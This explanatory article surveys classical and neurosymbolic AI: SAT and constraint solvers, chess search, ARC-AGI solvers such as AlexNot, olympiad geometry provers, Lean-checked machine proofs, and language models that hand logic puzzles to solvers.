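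SAT solvers are now ordinary industrial tools. Chip designers use them to check that two versions of a circuit behave identically. Conda, a tool for installing scientific software, uses one to find compatible versions of programs. Car makers use them to check which combinations of options they can build, which is close to what XCON did for DEC. XCON's rules described what to do at each step, so adding a rule could interfere with the others. A solver needs only a description of a valid configuration and works out the steps itself, though people still have to keep the description up to date. Amazon's cloud business runs a more general solver, which also handles arithmetic and text, about a billion times a day to check its customers' access rules.

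Solvers can also settle questions that nobody could answer by hand. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The proof was 200 terabytes long, and other programs can check it step by step.

### Constraint programming

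SAT restricts every variable to true or false, which is awkward for a timetable or a factory schedule. In constraint programming, a variable can have any number of values, and constraints say which combinations are allowed. Gene Freuder, one of the field's founders, gives Sudoku as an example in an interview in Scallan's *Thinking big* (2026). The variables are the 81 squares, the values are the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints are that no row, column or box repeats a digit.

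There are about 10⁷⁷ ways to fill an empty Sudoku grid with digits, too many to try one by one, so a solver alternates between guessing digits and crossing out those that no longer fit. Once a square contains a 5, the solver crosses out 5 in every other square in the same row, column and box. If that leaves a square with only one possible value, the solver fills it in and crosses out again. This often finishes an easy puzzle without guessing. The approach came out of classical AI. Freuder came across an early form of it at MIT's AI laboratory, in the vision part of a project to build a robot that could copy an arrangement of blocks. He was later told that the French railways scheduled their locomotives this way.

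Freuder called his long-term goal the Holy Grail. A person would state a problem, and the computer would solve it without anyone programming it. He told Scallan that chatbots are now bringing this about. Constraint solvers could already do the solving, at least in theory, since they can solve any constraint problem that is stated properly. In practice, he said, a solver might take the age of the universe, and a lot depends on how a person models the problem. For example, if the modeller doesn't specify that ten delivery vans are identical, the solver may try the same plan with the vans in each of 3.6 million orders. So solvers now do most of the reasoning, but modelling still takes skill.

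The best figures on how much of the speedup came from faster computers and how much from better algorithms are for a neighbouring field, mixed-integer programming, which minimises or maximises a total, such as cost, under constraints in the form of linear equations and inequalities. Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020 and estimated that computers had become 20 times faster and the algorithms 50 times faster, or 1,000 times in all. They thought this understated the algorithms' share, because new solvers finish some problems in seconds that the old ones would not finish in any reasonable time. Classical planners and geometry provers have also improved a lot without neural networks.

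### Chess

Chess is the most famous success of classical search, where alpha-beta pruning made deep search possible. For example, if a program has found a move that leaves it a pawn ahead even after the best reply, it can reject any other move as soon as it finds a reply that wins the opponent a knight.

To confirm that a move is best, the program must examine every reply to it, but one good reply is enough to reject each alternative. In the best case, the program always tries the strongest moves first, and roughly every second level of the tree has one branch instead of 35. The number of positions then falls to about twice the square root of the full number, so the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. If it tried the weakest moves first, it would save nothing, so the method depends on good heuristics for ordering moves.

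Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½, ran on a supercomputer with 480 chips designed for chess. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute turn. Without pruning, it could have searched fewer than seven moves ahead in that time, counting each side's moves separately. With pruning and perfect move ordering, it could have searched about thirteen. It typically searched about twelve, and much further in critical lines. It scored the positions at the end of each line using some 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure, and its engineers set many of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters.

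Chess programs have improved through better algorithms as well as faster hardware. Michael Hippke estimated in 2020 that Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 with no neural network, would have played at Deep Blue's level on a 486 home computer from 1994. So a desktop computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. Hippke estimated that the better algorithms were equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power.

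Most of that gain came from heuristics that skip parts of the search. In one, the program tests what would happen if it passed its turn. If its position would still be winning, the opponent would have avoided that position, so the program can usually ignore it. Another heuristic gives moves late in the ordering a shallow search, followed by a full one only if the first result is promising. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these shortcuts can be wrong, but they cut the average number of branches at each step to around two, compared with about six for perfect alpha-beta.

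Newell and Simon expected heuristic knowledge to matter more than brute force, and in this respect they were partly right. Stockfish's developers also found a way to decide which rules to trust. Volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the current version and a version with one proposed change, and the developers keep the change only if the results justify it. Much of the extra computing power since the 1990s has therefore gone into testing human ideas. Few fields can do this, because few have a test as easy to run and as decisive as winning a game.

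The hand-written rules for judging positions fared worse. In 2018 Yu Nasu designed NNUE, a small neural network for shogi programs that scores positions quickly on an ordinary processor. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square relative to the king. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish adopted the design in August 2020 and kept its existing search. In the developers' tests, the new version gained about 90 Elo points, winning nearly three games for every one it lost, even though it examined fewer positions a second.

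For a while Stockfish used a trained network to score some positions and its old hand-written rules to score others. In 2023 its developers deleted the rules because they no longer added any strength. Stockfish still uses classical search, guided by many hand-written heuristics, but the network now judges how good a position is. The old rules did contribute to the first networks, which the developers trained on scores from Stockfish searches that used those rules.

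Networks can also play chess without search. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained one to choose moves directly, using millions of games in which Stockfish had scored the moves. It reached roughly grandmaster level in fast online games, which is far better than expected for a program without search but still far weaker than Stockfish.

The old methods succeeded more completely in checkers, the game Samuel worked on in the 1950s. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They searched forward from the opening position and backward from a database of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion of them. The computation ran on dozens of computers over 18 years. Chess has far too many positions to solve this way.

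### Abstract puzzles

SAT problems and chess come with their rules, but a program solving the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, has to find the rule itself. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the puzzles in 2019 to test how well a program handles problems it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. One might be to slide every red shape down until it hits something.

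For a while, symbolic search was the best approach to ARC. The winners of a 2020 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts programming competitions, wrote a library of basic operations on grids and searched through combinations of them for one that fitted the examples. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) quotes a later interview in which Chollet said that crude enumeration could solve ARC at human level given the right language for writing the programs. But finding that language is most of the difficulty, and search does not do it. Lenat's AM also depended on a language in which short programs happened to be interesting.

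Even with a good library, search runs into the combinatorial explosion. With 100 operations, there are a million programs three operations long and a trillion six long. This matters for the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2 (2025), because its puzzles usually combine two or more rules and so tend to need longer programs. Its designers also removed or redesigned puzzles that were vulnerable to brute force, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

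AlexNot tests how far a program can get on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how the system searches for the program that best compresses the examples. A good rule is a short way of writing down a lot of data, so the system balances a program's errors against its length.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose the "after" grids in a puzzle contain 300 squares in ten possible colours. Listing every colour takes about 1,000 bits. If the program "mirror the grid from left to right" takes 20 bits and gets every square right, it scores 20. If it gets five squares wrong, each correction adds about 12 bits to give the square and its colour, so it scores about 80. A program that stores every example makes no errors, but it needs hundreds of bits and scores worse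 than either. The rule with the best score therefore tends to work on the next grid too.

AlexNot finds short programs by evolutionary search, which generally means varying the best candidates so far, scoring the results and keeping the better ones. Pattern-matchers guide the search towards likely programs, using concepts nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and whether two things are the same. AlexNot keeps many candidates at once and ends with a range of weighted answers. Anyone can read its programs. AM also created new programs by editing old ones, but it had no objective measure of improvement, which the compression score provides.

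AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or about 16 out of 120, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. The top three entries in the 2025 contest scored 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it. AlexNot's developers, Case and Danger, present their result as comparable to those three at a five-thousandth of the cost. The cost difference is impressive, but the scores are less comparable than they look, because the 2025 entries faced hidden puzzles, whereas Case and Danger could have looked at theirs.

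They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural network system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. NVIDIA reported 27.64 per cent for NVARC on the same leaderboard, so the symbolic half probably added about four points. NVARC's winning score of 24.0 per cent came from a different hidden set, so it isn't directly comparable.

Neural systems have since improved greatly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8. Those models can draw on large data centres, but contest entries, which have to run offline on modest hardware, improved almost as much. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, when four teams passed 85 per cent. AlexNot's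 four-point gain was over a system at 27 per cent, so it is weak evidence of what AlexNot could add to one at 91.

Symbolic search still appears in the leading entries. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write programs that might transform the grids, test them on the examples and revise them. The system still searches through explicit programs, as in 2020, but a neural network chooses which ones to try. It uses far more computing than AlexNot's search. It had four graphics processors for twelve hours, or about 12 minutes of graphics-processor time per puzzle if it used the whole allowance on 240 puzzles.

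Purely symbolic solvers also still need people to supply the concepts. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes one that uses evolution to find three things together: a way to divide a grid into objects, a program that changes the objects, and a way to turn them back into a grid. Its developers used another set of puzzles to find which concepts it lacked and added them by hand, which also raised its score on the original ARC-AGI. They acknowledge that it still scores below the strongest solvers. This is the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck again on a much smaller scale, since the concepts behind ARC puzzles are few and general compared with what a doctor knows.

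More computing power would probably not have raised AlexNot's score much. On the contest's hardware, it works through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, out of an allowance of twelve hours. Longer searches would have been an easy improvement if they helped much. Its score is more likely limited by the operations and pattern-matchers available to it.

Case and Danger call AlexNot a proof of concept and write that "we do not think our field should return to pure-symbolic AI". They want to show that symbolic reasoning can help AI build models of cause and effect cheaply, on ordinary hardware, and in a form people can read and check. A variant, AlexNot-ODE, recovers known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements. In these fields, a readable formula is worth more than an accurate prediction from a network nobody can interpret. The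 project also used neural networks, since Anthropic's Claude models helped with its code and research.

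## What do mathematics and software verification show about combining the two?

It is hard to tell from the ARC puzzles how much the symbolic half of a combined system adds. Geometry gives a clearer answer, because researchers have run purely symbolic programs and hybrids on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected the problems from olympiads since 2000, keeping only those that their program's notation could express, about three-quarters of the classical geometry problems. They estimate that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of the 30.

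### How a geometry engine works

The symbolic part of these systems is a deduction engine that uses forward chaining, like the kitchen program, but has about 75 rules, such as "if M is the midpoint of AB, then AM equals MB".

In the simplest example Trinh and colleagues give, the problem is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. The engine runs out of new facts to deduce before it reaches the goal, because its rules compare triangles and the diagram contains only one. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates two triangles, ABD and ACD. Their sides match in pairs, so their angles do too, and the engine finishes the proof at once.

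The engine's rules describe the points in a diagram but never add new ones. A program that could add any point would have infinitely many choices at every step, an extreme form of combinatorial explosion. Researchers have worked on this problem since the first geometry programs of 1959.

Olympiad proofs also involve a lot of adding and subtracting angles, which if-then rules handle badly. Trinh and colleagues gave the engine a second component, which turns equalities into linear equations and combines them. For example, a − b = b − c gives a + c = 2b, and d − c = a − d gives a + c = 2d, so b = d, although neither starting equation contains both b and d. The two components take turns until neither finds anything more, usually within seconds or minutes. The rules alone solved 7 of the 30 problems, and the rules with the algebra solved 14.

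### Wu's method

In 1978 the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a different method that needs no extra points. It gives every point coordinates and turns the problem into polynomial equations. In the same triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). Then "AB equals AC" becomes c(c − 2x) = 0, and "the angles at B and C are equal" becomes y(c − 2x) = 0. Multiplying the second expression by c gives y times the first. The conclusion therefore holds whenever the assumption does, unless c is zero, when B and C are the same point and there is no triangle. Wu's method uses a kind of long division to do this for many equations at once, and lists the exceptions automatically.

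In theory this settles every problem in the set, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and the proof is a calculation that nobody can follow. Trinh and colleagues credited Wu's method with 10 problems, allowing up to 48 hours for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it on a laptop and got 15, although their software could express only 26 of the 30. It solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds. Together with the deduction engine, it solved 21 within five minutes each. The first comparison clearly understated what the old method could do, and the same may have happened in other fields where researchers had less reason to check.

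### AlphaGeometry and its rivals

AlphaGeometry, built by Trinh and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, uses a neural network only to propose new points. A symbolic deduction engine tries the problem first. If it gets stuck, the network, a small language model, reads the problem and writes one line, such as "construct D as the midpoint of BC", and the engine tries again with the extra point. The program pursues up to 512 promising sets of constructions at once. A useless point wastes time but should not lead to a false proof, because the engine makes every deduction.

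The network learned this without seeing any human proofs. The team generated nearly a billion random diagrams and had the engine deduce whatever it could from each. For each conclusion, another program traced which facts and points the proof had used. Some proofs used a point that was neither mentioned in the conclusion nor needed to draw the rest of the diagram, and the network needed these examples. The process ran for three days on 100,000 processors and produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included an added point.

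Several stronger systems followed. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaGeometry 2, which has a larger network, a notation that covers more problems, and an engine more than 300 times faster. It also runs several searches in parallel that share the facts they prove. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents TongGeometry, a similar hybrid built by a team in Beijing.

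HAGeo, which Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, looks for coincidences in a diagram and has no neural network. It calculates the numerical position of everything in the diagram and checks, for example, whether three lines meet at one point or whether the midpoint of a segment lies on some circle. Such coincidences are probably not accidental, so the program treats the points where they occur as candidates. It adds points in six rounds, mostly choosing among these candidates, then runs the engine, and repeats this up to 4,096 times with different choices.

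| System | Source of new points | Solved out of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone | None | 15 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
| Wu's method (1978) | None needed | 15 (earlier report: 10) | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with older heuristics | Hand-written rules | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
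| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | None | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | Neural network | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | Chance | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | Hand-written heuristics | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| TongGeometry | Neural network | 30 | Zhang and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Neural network | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

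### What each part contributes

The original ablations seemed to show that AlphaGeometry needed both its symbolic engine and its neural network. GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, solved none of the problems when it wrote whole proofs. The engine solved 14 alone, 15 with points suggested by GPT-4, and 25 with points suggested by a network trained on the engine's proofs. Advocates of hybrids often cite AlphaGeometry, and Scientific American called it arguably one of the most sophisticated examples of using symbolic techniques to improve a neural network.

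Duan and colleagues' engine took 1.75 seconds per problem on average, while AlphaGeometry's took 43. With the faster engine, they could add points at random and still solve as many problems as were reported for AlphaGeometry. So AlphaGeometry's network mostly saved computation, at least on these 30 problems, and a better-written engine could save as much.

Thirty problems is a small test, and Duan and colleagues thought most of them fairly easy, so they assembled 409 more that users of a mathematics site had rated for difficulty. AlphaGeometry solved 43 per cent of these, the random-points method 50 per cent and HAGeo 64 per cent with a comparable number of attempts. This test does not isolate the network's effect either, because AlphaGeometry ran with its own slow engine. Four times as many attempts raised HAGeo's score only to 70 per cent, and it still solved 9 of the 65 hardest problems,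 so brute-force search still reaches a limit, as it did in the 1970s, though a higher one.

The networks still matter on harder problems. Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry 2 on all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they counted as 50. Its engine alone solved 16 and the full system 42, slightly more than an average gold medallist. But the network needed a lot of search. On the 26 problems that the full system solved only by adding points, the network's single best guess was enough for 2. Trying 32 suggestions per problem raised that to 9, and the remaining 17 needed the full search.

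Testing the system with either the engine or the network removed also understates the engine's importance, because the engine generated all of the network's training examples. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a hybrid that starts with a language model that already has some mathematical ability and trains it on only 100,000 generated problems, a thousandth as many as AlphaGeometry used. It solves 22 of the 30 problems.

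Geometry therefore supports two kinds of revival. HAGeo is almost entirely classical AI, and it beats an average gold medallist while running on ordinary processors. AlphaGeometry 2, a hybrid, does better still. Both depend on plane geometry having a small, complete set of rules, which few fields have. HAGeo's engine also uses algebraic methods that Trinh and colleagues developed for AlphaGeometry, so its results do not show what programmers in 1980 could have achieved with only a faster computer.

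Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs. One step assumed that three points lay on a line, which no earlier step had established. The error came from the symbolic engine, which was supposed to be the reliable half of the system. An engine with dozens of rules and thousands of lines of code can contain bugs.

### Lean and AlphaProof

Proof assistants deal with this danger by separating the search for a proof from the checking. They descend from Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began in the late 1960s. In Lean, the one most AI researchers use, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a finished proof against a few fixed rules of logic, so errors elsewhere in Lean can't let a false theorem through.

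A user states a theorem and gives commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Suppose the theorem is that there is always a prime larger than any given number n. One useful tactic introduces a number p, the smallest factor (above 1) of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Every number from 2 to n divides n!, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. So p must be larger than n, and it is prime because it is the smallest factor. The rest is routine, but someone has to think of p, as with the extra point in the triangle.

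AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, learned to choose tactics much as AlphaZero learned to choose chess moves. Its network takes what remains to be proved as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean, and the network learns from the proofs that Lean accepts.

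Unlike a chess program, which can practise from the same starting position every time, AlphaProof needed many different theorems, and people had written too few in Lean. The team therefore used a language model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but this hardly mattered because each was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving. The main training took about 80,000 days of processor time on Google's specialised chips. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on them before trying again.

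At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem overall, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes. People first had to translate the problems into formal notation, and the systems took two to three days, while contestants get nine hours over two days.

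### Gold medals without Lean

A year later Google reached gold-medal standard with a language model that wrote ordinary prose. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the official questions and solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, writing proofs that the olympiad's graders marked. OpenAI's model also solved five, and both companies used general-purpose reasoning models, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025).

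Formal methods reached the same level that summer. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a language model that writes proofs in Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. It first proves many small intermediate results and keeps the useful ones for the main proof. With a separate geometry engine, it proved five of the six problems, although the most demanding setting can take days. The engine solved the geometry problem in two seconds after a person had written it in formal notation.

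So by 2025 a network no longer needed a proof checker to do well at the olympiad, and working without one was faster. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing Lean, because Google's model had also improved in other ways between the two contests. But the result is what one would expect if Lean had been making up for a weakness of earlier networks. At the 2026 olympiad, language models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

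### A checker for machine-written mathematics

Lean became more important in 2026 because AI systems had begun to prove new theorems, which lack the known answers and experienced graders that Olympiad problems have.

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus into a very sharp peak, but according to the conjecture they cannot stay focused for long, so the peak is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians had proved it only in two dimensions, in 2019, and OpenAI's proof covers all dimensions. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The key step was an auxiliary equation that a neural network came up with. As with the midpoint in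 the triangle, the difficulty was in finding something that the problem did not mention.

The symbolic part of AlphaGeometry wrote nearly all of each proof, whereas here Lean came in after the network had finished. Lean's role was much smaller than the one Newell and Simon had in mind when they claimed that manipulating symbols was sufficient for general intelligence. Lean manipulates symbols reliably, but it could not have proved the local smoothing conjecture without being given the proof. Some of its tactics do a little reasoning, such as rearranging an algebraic expression or combining inequalities, which saves a great deal of tedious work but doesn't supply the ideas for a proof.

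A checker can still be valuable without improving a system's score. If a model writes 200 proofs and 10 contain a mistake, removing the checker would not change the number of correct proofs, but nobody would know which 10 to distrust, and the errors might spread into later work. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 188 papers that OpenAI had released by 7 October in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields. It marks those with a Lean version and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Human experts would need years to referee so many papers properly.

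Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If that statement accidentally includes a condition that no number can meet, such as being above 5 and below 4, any conclusion follows and Lean accepts it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. That article is about a second proof that OpenAI released in October, which disproved the long-standing assumption that the hardest satisfiability problems take exponential time. The proof has not yet made practical solvers any faster.

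The formal statement may also cover less than the paper does. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says, roughly, that any four-dimensional shape that can be stretched into a sphere can also be turned into one smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and anyone who wants to rely on that stronger result has to read the papers.

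Still, reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than checking a proof that may be hundreds of pages long. The difficulty used to be the time needed to write the formal version. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) gives a traditional estimate of 40 hours of human work per textbook page, and says that OpenAI's Lean verification of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, took 17 hours. The two figures do not give an exact saving, because one counts computer time and the other a specialist's time. But few mathematicians formalised their work when each page took 40 hours, and a language model can now do it in a day or so.

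Of the four kinds of revival, this looks most like old methods with machine-written content. Logicians had worked out the rules of proof long before Lean, and proof checkers have existed for more than half a century. The change was that machines could write the proofs. This worked in mathematics partly because the rules are few and never change, so a program can reject a bad proof without understanding it. Cyc's staff had no such test for new rules about everyday life, such as what people usually do at breakfast.

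### Software that comes with a proof

John McCarthy suggested in the early 1960s that programmers should prove their programs correct instead of just debugging them, and have a computer check the proofs. Proofs are attractive because tests can only try some of the possible inputs. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so trying a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

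Rare inputs can cause errors. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch described a mistake that had been in a standard Java search routine for about nine years. The routine found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the total. On lists of more than about a billion items, the total could become too large for the computer to store as an ordinary whole number, and the program crashed. Nobody had noticed because hardly anyone had lists that long. An attempt to prove the routine safe would have failed at that addition.

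Despite this, programmers rarely proved anything, because it took so long. The best-known success is seL4, a kernel, which is the central part of an operating system. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly one working day per person for every two lines of code.

The logic was already decades old by then and computers were getting faster, so the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. Lean can check claims about programs as well as mathematical theorems. Language models that can translate a long mathematical proof into Lean in about a day should therefore be able to do much of that work.

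The value of such a proof depends on what it establishes. The seL4 proof covers everything in the kernel's specification. Proving only that a program never makes a memory error, such as writing outside the space set aside for its data, is easier but guarantees much less, because a program without memory errors can still give the wrong answer.

It also avoids the hardest part of verification, which is writing down what the program should do. A memory error means much the same thing in every program, so nobody has to explain what a particular program is for. Writing the specification for seL4 was a large piece of work in itself, and for a program like MYCIN it would be harder still. A proof that MYCIN never crashed would not have helped the patient with cholera. To prove that its advice was good, somebody would first have to define good medical advice precisely enough for a computer to check.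 Language models have made proofs much easier to produce, but the usefulness of a proof still depends on the statement somebody chose to prove.

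## Do language models still need a symbolic solver or planner?

Outside mathematics, it is less obvious what a classical program can add to a language model. That depends partly on how the two are joined. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, sorted hybrids into six types in *The Third AI Summer* (2022). The table gives an example of each.

| How the parts fit together | Example |
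|---|---|
| A neural network takes in symbols and produces symbols | A translation program that turns English words into French ones |
| A symbolic program calls on a network | AlphaGo, whose tree search uses a network to judge positions |
| A network turns raw data into symbols for a symbolic program | Mao's system for answering questions about pictures |
| Symbolic rules supply a network's training examples | A network that learned integration from pairs of formulas |
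| Logical rules become part of a network's structure or training | Logic Tensor Networks, which train a network to satisfy logical statements |
| A network calls on a symbolic reasoner when it needs one | A chatbot that passes a logic puzzle to a solver |

Kautz now works mainly on the last design. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes his research as enabling language models to use formal reasoning tools, and he titled a 2025 article "Tools Are All You Need".

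### Translating a puzzle for a solver

In 2023, three teams built systems in which a language model translates a problem into formulas and an existing solver works out the answer. They named them Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM. An invented puzzle shows how the method works:

Ada, Ben and Cal each give one talk, in slots 1, 2 and 3. Ada speaks before Ben. Cal does not speak first. Which of these must be true?

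- (A) Ada speaks first.
- (B) Ben speaks last.
- (C) Cal speaks second.

The language model creates a variable for each speaker's slot, which can be 1, 2 or 3, and writes a formula for each condition:

- ada, ben and cal are all different
- ada < ben
- cal ≠ 1

It passes these to a solver such as Z3, which handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false statements. To test option A, the program adds its negation, ada ≠ 1. Nobody can then speak first, because Cal is not allowed to and Ben has to follow Ada. The solver reports that no arrangement fits, so option A must be true. To test option B, the program adds ben ≠ 3 instead, and the solver finds the order Ada, Ben, Cal, so option B need not be true. The same order rules out option C, and the program answers A.

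*Sequent-Prover* (2026) explains that Z3 may also return "unknown", for instance because it ran out of time, or an error message if it cannot read the formulas. Logic-LM sends error messages back to the language model, which tries to repair the formulas. LINC has the model translate the problem several times and takes the most common answer. SatLM prompts the model for formulas that stay close to the wording of the problem.

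These systems helped GPT-4 a lot on some tests. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares their published scores with GPT-4's when it reasons step by step in English. On puzzles about the order of objects, Logic-LM scored 88 per cent and GPT-4 alone 75. On a test made of simple facts and rules, LINC scored 98 per cent and GPT-4 alone 68. But on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, GPT-4 alone scored 35 per cent and Logic-LM 20, no better than guessing among five options. Logic-LM reached 43 per cent only by falling back on GPT-4's own reasoning whenever the translation failed.

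### Translation errors

On the LSAT questions, the solver could run only a third of Logic-LM's translations, and 60 per cent of those led to the right answer. Smaller models have particular trouble with solver languages that few programmers use, though extra training helps a good deal, according to *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025).

Formulas that run but mean the wrong thing are worse, because no error message appears. Suppose the language model misreads "Cal does not speak first" as "Cal does not speak last" and writes cal ≠ 3. Ben must then speak last, so the solver proves option B, which follows from the formulas but is the wrong answer to the original question. As with Lean, the guarantee covers only the formalised version of the problem.

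Ni and colleagues reduced such errors by having GPT-4 draft twenty different plans for translating each question and write a program from each. Their system discards any program that supports no option or more than one, then takes a vote among the rest. If a program omits the rule that the speakers need different slots, for example, none of the three options follows and the system discards it. This raised the LSAT score to 78 per cent, more than twice what GPT-4 scored alone. Without the discarding step, the score was 45 per cent.

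This check would not catch the misreading of "first" as "last", because that misreading supports exactly one option. Only the vote could correct it. The check also relies on knowing that exactly one option is right, which is guaranteed for exam questions but not for planning a hospital rota.

Translation is even harder when a problem depends on unstated information. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared GPT-4o reasoning in English with GPT-4o writing programs for a solver. In one test, GPT-4o had to work out from clues which house has which colour, owner and pet. Six houses with six features each allow about 10¹⁷ arrangements. Using a solver raised GPT-4o's score from 28 to 72 per cent overall, and from 9 to 62 per cent on the hard puzzles. CodeLlama, a much weaker model, scored 20 per cent on the hard puzzles with a solver,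 higher than GPT-4o without one.

In another test, GPT-4o had to derive a conclusion from facts in ordinary English, and using a solver cut its score from 82 to 27 per cent. Such facts leave out what readers take for granted, and a solver cannot use a rule that nobody wrote down. MYCIN failed the cholera patient for the same reason. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since GPT-4o had no example to follow and had to write Prolog, a logic-programming language in which it made far more mistakes than in Python. Even so, it makes sense that a solver helps when a problem states all the facts and rules needed and has a great many possibilities to search.

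### Do newer models still gain?

GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer fairly quickly, whereas reasoning models work through a problem at length and can backtrack when a possibility fails. Ni and colleagues ran their system on three other models, again with the LSAT questions.

| Model | Alone | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 93.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7% | 95.4% |

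Models that did better alone gained less from the solver, and Kimi-K2.5 gained nothing. It got 220 of the 230 questions right without help, and Ni and colleagues found labelling problems in the test, so there was hardly any room for improvement. The comparison also favours the solver, because the system made ten attempts at each question and each model alone made one. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still did substantially better with the solver when Ni and colleagues gave them equal numbers of attempts with and without it. By early 2026 the gain had shrunk, but some models still benefited.

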